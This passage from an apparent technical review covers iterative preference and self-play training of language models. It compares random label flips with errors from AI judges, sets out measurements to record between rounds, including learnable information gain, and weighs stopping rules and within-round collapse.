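| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

If each wrong label cancelled one right one, swapping 10% of the labels would leave 80% of the gain and swapping 30% would leave 40%. The first round fits this well. The gain over 50% was 8.2 points with no swaps, and 83% of it remained with 10% swapped and 37% with 30% swapped. By the third round, only 70% and 23% remained. Every run with swapped labels scored lower in the third round than in the second, while the run without them kept improving. Some of the drops are within the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts, but in a length-controlled comparison with GPT-4.1-nano's own answers, iterative DPO fell further, from 28.7% to 23.4%.

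Fu and Xue attribute the late decline to the reference model, because each round starts from a policy that has absorbed the previous round's errors and also uses it as the baseline. Their method instead uses a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far as the baseline, and learns the weights from preference pairs. After three rounds, it reached 68.4% with 10% of labels swapped and 58.9% with 30%. With no labels swapped, it raised the score from 63.9% to 70.8%, so it also helps without injected noise. With 50% or more swapped, it helped little or could not restore progress. rDPO reached 65.9% with 10% of labels swapped, well above any round of ordinary DPO.

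### How a judge's errors differ from random flips

Random flips affect obvious and close pairs equally, whereas a judge mostly errs on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a quality gap of 2.70 and half a gap of 0.30, with the judge's noise at its usual value of 1. The judge mislabels 3% of the first group and 42% of the second, or about 22% overall. If the useful signal is proportional to the gap, as in the earlier calculation, 87% of it remains. Random flips at the same overall rate would leave only 56%. Experiments that inject random noise can therefore overstate the damage from a judge with the same error rate.

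*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents a version of DPO in which the probability of a wrong label varies from pair to pair, whereas cDPO uses one rate for all pairs. Such a loss could treat the labels of clear pairs in a round as more reliable than those of close pairs, if it estimated their error rates well.

Injecting random label noise can also understate the damage a real judge does, because a judge's errors often favour the same kind of answer. Suppose 10,000 pairs each contain two equally good answers. If the labels are random, the number of pairs favouring the longer answer and the number favouring the shorter one will typically differ by around 100. If the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the longer answers will lead by 2,000, and the judge will favour them again in the next round. Fu and Xue's run with half its labels swapped illustrates the milder effect of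 random errors. Its labels contained no information about quality, yet after three rounds the policy was only about a point worse than at the start.

PairRM's bias toward longer answers fits the more harmful case. Over Wu and colleagues' three rounds of IPO, the average answer grew from 1,693 characters after the first round to 2,760 after the third. PairRM ranked the final IPO policy's answers above the final SPPO policy's, although SPPO scored higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge.

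## Measuring learnability and accuracy between rounds and deciding when to stop

PairRM's preference for the IPO policy illustrates why scores from the judge that labels the pairs are a poor measure of progress. Checking the training loop between rounds therefore requires a second judge and prompts that the policy never trains on.

### Fixing the prompts and the judge

Before the first round, researchers should set aside a fixed set of prompts. After each round, the updated policy samples answers to these prompts, the training judge scores them and the selection rule picks a pair, as in the training loop. These pairs never enter training. Because the prompts stay the same, any change in the pairs comes from the policy, the judge or the selection rule.

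A training loop that generates its own prompts needs a second evaluation sample, drawn from each round's new prompts, because label accuracy can rise on a fixed pool while falling on the newest problems, as in EasyRL.

The outside judge should come from a different model family than the policy and the training judge, and its version, instructions and settings should stay fixed. A model with downloadable weights is safer than a hosted one, which its provider may update or withdraw. If a change is unavoidable, the new judge can rescore the saved pairs from round one to show how far the two scales differ. A few hundred human-labeled pairs can be used to check the outside judge. They should include close pairs, because a judge that is accurate on obvious pairs may do no better than chance on close ones.

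### What to record after each round

The first measurement is the *score gap*. The outside judge scores each response separately, and the gap is the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. It differs from the margin, which comes from the training judge. The gap can fall because labels are reversed or because the responses grow more alike. Averaging the absolute score difference within each pair helps separate these causes, because reversing a label does not change that difference. However, random scoring errors keep this average above zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of $\tau$, two equally good answers will differ by about $1.13\,\tau$ on average.

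The next measurement is the similarity of the two responses, computed with a text encoder that stays fixed. The policy's own representations are less suitable because training can change the similarity they give for the same two texts. Similarity also doesn't indicate quality, as the two solutions ending in 42 and 43 showed.

Xiang and colleagues averaged the per-token probability under the original prompt across chosen and rejected responses together, which can hide a rejected response that the policy would hardly ever write. It is better to record the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately and compare both with those of the policy's ordinary samples. A rising probability isn't always an improvement, since a policy that has narrowed to a few stock answers also gives them a high probability. Measuring the same pairs before and after training also shows whether the chosen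 responses have become less probable, which is known as likelihood displacement.

To estimate label accuracy, the outside judge compares each pair twice, with the positions swapped. It confirms the label if it prefers the chosen response both times and contradicts the label if it prefers the rejected one both times. Otherwise, the label counts as unsure. The record should list these three shares separately. In the filtered dataset from Xiang and colleagues, GPT-4o confirmed 80.5% of the labels and contradicted 2%, so the accuracy was about 89% if half of the unsure labels were right. A judge that picks at random confirms 25%, contradicts 25% and is unsure about the other half, so a growing unsure share suggests that the answers are becoming hard to tell apart. This check misses any bias that the two judges share. For example, if both favour long answers, the outside judge will confirm the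 training judge's mistakes.

Average response length and the share of answers that reach the length limit are easy to record. For example, the contrastive-principles baseline's answers were 79% longer in the round before it collapsed. But longer answers can also be better, and training can introduce other faults, such as false confidence or flattery, without making answers longer.

The last measurement is a test scored without a judge, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass automatic checks. It can reveal damage that both judges miss, but it cannot measure the quality of open-ended answers. A policy may also get better at conversation while getting worse at arithmetic, so researchers should use one test close to the training task and one further away, and report the two scores separately.

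### How many pairs to check

Xiang and colleagues judged 200 pairs. If a share $a$ of $n$ labels is right, the 95% interval is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With $a$ at 80% and $n$ at 200, the interval is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, so chance could explain a fall to 75% in the next round. The next round's estimate also has sampling error, which widens the interval for the difference between the two rounds to plus or minus 8.2 points.

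A team needs about 1,100 pairs in each round to detect a true fall in label accuracy from 80% to 75% four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes only about 290. Using the same prompts every round lowers these numbers if the same prompts tend to get wrong labels each time. For instance, if 10% of prompts go from a right label to a wrong one and 5% go the other way, about 460 pairs are enough to detect the five-point fall.

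The outside judge's errors further increase the number of pairs needed. If the judge is right 85% of the time, whether or not the label is correct, it will measure true accuracies of 80% and 75% as 71% and 67.5%. The measured drop is then 3.5 points instead of 5, and detecting it takes two and a half times as many pairs.

The outside judge also becomes less accurate as the quality gap narrows. In the running example, the training judge is right 58% of the time at a gap of 0.30, and an outside judge with half as much noise is right 66% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 53% of pairs. That agreement rate is the measured accuracy, and it is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing with a sample of 200 pairs. Human labels are most useful on these close pairs.

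### Learnable information gain

Judged accuracy and the outside test both need some source of right answers. Wang and colleagues, in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure that needs only the text of two successive rounds. They fine-tune a small language model, Pythia 160M, for one pass over the previous round's questions and answers, joined together as plain text. They then compare how well this model predicts the old data and the new. If $M_{t-1}$ is the small model fitted to round $t-1$, the cost of a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is

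$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_k \log M_{t-1}(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

This is the average surprise per token, where $|x|$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th. The learnable information gain of round $t$ is the average cost of its data minus the average cost of the previous round's data:

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

A positive gain means that the new round contains text that the old round did not prepare the small model to predict. If the small model matches the old data's distribution exactly, the gain also equals

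$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution $p_t$ is from the old one. The entropy $H$ measures how varied each distribution is.

These terms can cancel. Suppose half of last round's answers about commuting in Southampton named the bus and half named the car, and treat each answer as a single token. A small model that has learned this assigns each answer a loss of 0.69. If 90% of the new answers name the bus, the loss on each is still 0.69 and the gain is zero, because an equal fall in entropy offsets the divergence of 0.37. The policy's answers have changed considerably, but they contain nothing new. If some of the new answers name the tram instead, the gain is positive, whether or not that answer is correct.

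The measure could be biased upwards because the small model has trained on the old data but not on the new. It may predict the old data slightly better even when both rounds come from the same distribution. Training for only one pass limits this advantage, and scoring old data held back from training would remove it.

Wang and colleagues stop training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two consecutive rounds.

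### The fifteen-round run

The fifteen-round run mentioned at the start used a plain loop based on R-Zero with Qwen3 4B. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of variety in wording fluctuated during the run but did not predict the decline.

Variety in wording may have been the wrong kind of diversity to track. At five points in the run, Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and counted the different correct ways of reaching the answer:

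| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 41.6% | 42.3% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| At least one of eight samples correct | 73.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
| Distinct correct solution paths per problem | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.41 |

The number of correct paths peaked in round 3 and began to fall one round before accuracy did. The first drop was small enough that, at the time, it could have been noise. By round 15 the policy had lost nearly half of its correct paths, as expected when a model keeps training on its own most common answers.

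Wang and colleagues say accuracy began to decline in round 9, which would give the gain a lead of six rounds. Their figures suggest a shorter lead, since accuracy in round 8 was already 4.7 points below its peak.

### Stopping on the gain or on held-out accuracy

They also tracked the gain in five other methods, each trained for fifteen rounds from the same model. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer, and Absolute Zero has a model invent and solve coding tasks. The other three are R-Zero, a variant of it called R-Diverse that discourages repetitive questions, and SPIN, the only one of the six methods that trains on preference pairs. The table gives the mathematics accuracy of the checkpoint each rule would have returned, with the round in parentheses. The held-out rule keeps the best checkpoint so far and stops when accuracy has not improved for two rounds.

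| Method | Round 15 | Stop on held-out accuracy | Stop on information gain | Best checkpoint on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 28.93% | 42.99% (4) | 42.99% (4) | 42.99% (4) |
| STaR | 36.37% | 45.18% (8) | 44.87% (6) | 45.43% (9) |
| SPIN | 37.41% | 47.55% (7) | 46.61% (6) | 47.55% (7) |
| Absolute Zero | 41.58% | 48.11% (8) | 47.22% (7) | 48.27% (9) |
| R-Zero | 44.32% | 48.62% (10) | 47.86% (8) | 48.74% (9) |
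| R-Diverse | 45.47% | 49.58% (9) | 48.36% (7) | 49.91% (8) |
| Average | 39.01% | 47.01% | 46.32% | 47.15% |

Either rule avoids most of the damage from training too long. Stopping on held-out accuracy did slightly better on average and was never worse, so a team with a few hundred suitable questions with known answers has little reason to prefer the gain. The gain needs no answers and stops training sooner. Stopping on held-out accuracy takes two rounds of training past the best checkpoint to identify it, so training runs for about 9.7 rounds on average, compared with 6.3 for the gain. The comparison also favours held-out accuracy because the task has exact answers, which most requests to an assistant do not have.

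In the STaR run, the gain fell below the threshold four rounds before accuracy peaked. The policy was still improving on text that contained almost nothing new, so a gain near zero does not mean there is nothing left to learn.

The measurement takes little compute. Fitting the small model and scoring the data took 0.35 GPU-hours per round, which added 4.1% to the compute used to train a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The stopping round was fairly stable when Wang and colleagues resampled only a quarter of each round's data. In 77.6% of the trials, training stopped at the same round as with the full data, and in the rest it stopped at most two rounds away.

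The gain also fell below the threshold one round before the peak when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and Qwen3 4B on code. When a run switched from mathematics to code partway through, a small model fitted to the last mathematics round signaled the peak two rounds late. Refitting it to the first code round restored the one-round lead.

### New text with wrong labels

The main weakness of learnable information gain for preference pairs is that it measures how novel the text is, not whether the labels are correct. If the small model reads both responses in every pair, reversing all the labels in a round would not change the gain.

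Wang and colleagues describe a version for DPO that multiplies each pair's loss by the gain of its chosen response, or by zero if that gain is negative. Their main experiments use GRPO, so there is little evidence about how well the DPO version would work. The weighting could make label errors worse. If the judge prefers an answer because of an unfamiliar mistake, the mistake makes the text harder to predict, so the mislabelled pair gets extra weight. The weight also ignores the rejected response, although earlier experiments found that its quality and probability matter a lot.

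Meaningless text also has a high gain, because it is hard to predict. *Epiplexity*, a measure that Liu and colleagues used some months earlier, is meant to exclude this kind of noise. It adds up how much better a model predicts each token after training than it did when it first processed that token. Random characters score low because no amount of training makes them predictable. During self-play on coding tasks, however, epiplexity fluctuated sharply between iterations, and it depended on the size of the model used to compute it. Liu and colleagues state that it cannot replace task accuracy, because some of what a model can learn from the data is irrelevant to the task.

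Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on data quality in *Survive or Collapse*. In their loop, Qwen3 4B writes Python programs, then predicts what they print. A filter runs every program twice and admits it to the training data only if it works and gives the same output both times. With this filter, accuracy rose from 14% to 67% even when the only reward for an answer was agreement with the model's other answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including one based on the program's real output.

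The researchers conclude that filtering the data matters more than designing the reward, but their second experiment narrows this claim. It used a small artificial language whose programs always give one definite result. Unfiltered runs that rewarded the true answer stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, ending at 50% and 58%, while those that rewarded agreement fell to 38% and 18%. The correct reward prevented collapse in this unambiguous language, but the models trained with it hardly learned anything.

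Pu and colleagues then let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed the filter. They tracked the average reward for agreement minus the true accuracy of the answers. With 5% of the bad programs admitted, this difference rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new problems of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% admitted, but only 0.4% with 40% admitted.

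Even then, the average over several kinds of test was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, because the other tests offset the collapse on the task that the policy was training for. This is good evidence for reporting each outside test separately. In preference training, the counterpart to the early jump in the difference is a steady margin from the training judge while the outside judge confirms fewer of the training judge's labels.

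Damage from bad training data can take a long time to appear. In one run, the researchers used the strict filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the bad programs. Accuracy matched the fully filtered run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the fully filtered run. One or two good checks after a change to the data therefore do not show that the change is safe. The reason this run did worse than the one that admitted 5% from the start is unclear, though variation between runs may account for part of the difference.

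Learning eventually stalled under the strict filter too, because late in training fewer than 1% of new programs entered the training data and the policy had exhausted the older ones. The share of prompts that yield a usable pair is therefore also worth recording. In these experiments, that share rose only in collapsed runs, because questions that had been too easy for the policy became hard again.

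Loops can fail by running out of new material, which learnable information gain is suited to detecting, or by training on bad material, which only checks on the labels and prompts can detect.

### Collapse within a round

All these checks happen between rounds, which may be too late. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 on programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In one run with the 7B model, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, although the problems came from the same source throughout. In other runs, penalizing movement away from the reference model did not prevent the decline.

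Lin then trained the model in ten blocks of 20 steps. On average, 78% of the fall from a block's peak to its end happened in a single gradient step, and the sharpest declines came around step 17. Checking at the end of a block would reveal the damage only after it had happened. Some of this pattern may be noise, which produces large single-step drops and makes the highest of 20 readings exceed the last one even when nothing has changed, but noise cannot explain a fall from 81% to almost nothing.

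The same problem could occur within a round of DPO. One pass over 4,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes 125 updates, and a check between rounds tests the model only after the last one. Saving a checkpoint every 20 updates or so and running the outside test on each would reveal a sudden drop and leave a good version to return to. Lin did not test DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs within each round and may be less prone to sudden collapse.

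Returning to an earlier checkpoint can matter more than repairing the data. When Lin resumed training from the step-50 checkpoint of the long run, the pass rate was 81% after 20 more steps, compared with zero from the step-150 checkpoint. Each result comes from one run.

The early-stopping rule that Lin tested keeps the checkpoint with the highest pass rate in each block and continues from there. The next block can run for only three more steps than the current one took to reach its peak, within fixed limits. After ten blocks, the 7B model's pass rate averaged 22.2% over three runs with the rule and 11.8% over five runs of ordinary training. The intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 3B model's pass rate was 8.2% with the rule, 4.9% with ordinary training, and 9.5% with a method that makes its decisions between blocks.

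Changing the training method to GRPO raised the 7B model's final pass rate to 20.7% without a stopping rule, although the typical fall within a block was about as large as before. Adding early stopping to GRPO gave 17.0%, because one of the three runs dropped to zero in its final block. That run had ended the previous block at more than 30%, so anyone who had kept that checkpoint would have lost little.

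Lin's evaluations also show that a single test can be unreliable. Models trained for five ordinary blocks scored 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another. A larger model without further training scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Deciding what to do

A single bad reading is weak evidence of decline. If chance alone pushes a measurement past its threshold in 5% of rounds, the probability of at least one false alarm over ten rounds is 40%, but the probability of two in a row is only about 2%. It therefore makes sense to wait for a second bad round before stopping when the decline is gradual. A fall of ten points or more on a large outside test is a reason to stop at once.

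When researchers stop training, they should return to the best saved checkpoint, which is often not the latest one. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so they should choose the checkpoint using one half of the outside test and report its score on the other half.

In the table below, "gap" and "accuracy" are the outside judge's measurements, and "margin" is the training judge's. The actions combine remedies from separate experiments, and nobody has tested them as a complete procedure.

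| Pattern over two rounds | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Gap falling, accuracy steady | The responses are becoming alike, but the training judge can still rank them | Continue while the outside test improves. Sample more answers to find better chosen responses, and take moderately bad rejected ones from the current policy or a recent version. Stop if the outside test stays flat for two rounds |
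| Accuracy falling, margin steady | The training judge is confident but wrong, often because of a bias or unfamiliar answers | Do not train on the new pairs. Check whether the wrong labels favour longer answers, then replace the judge or retrain it on outside labels and relabel the pairs |
| Gap and accuracy both falling | The policy's answers differ too little for the judge to rank them reliably | Stop and return to the best checkpoint. Resume only with new prompts, known answers or a better judge |
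| Gap and accuracy both steady, outside test worsening | Both judges share a bias, or training is damaging abilities that the pairs do not cover | Return to the last good checkpoint. Have people check a sample of labels, and look at response length and the probability of the chosen responses. Then try fewer updates or a different loss |
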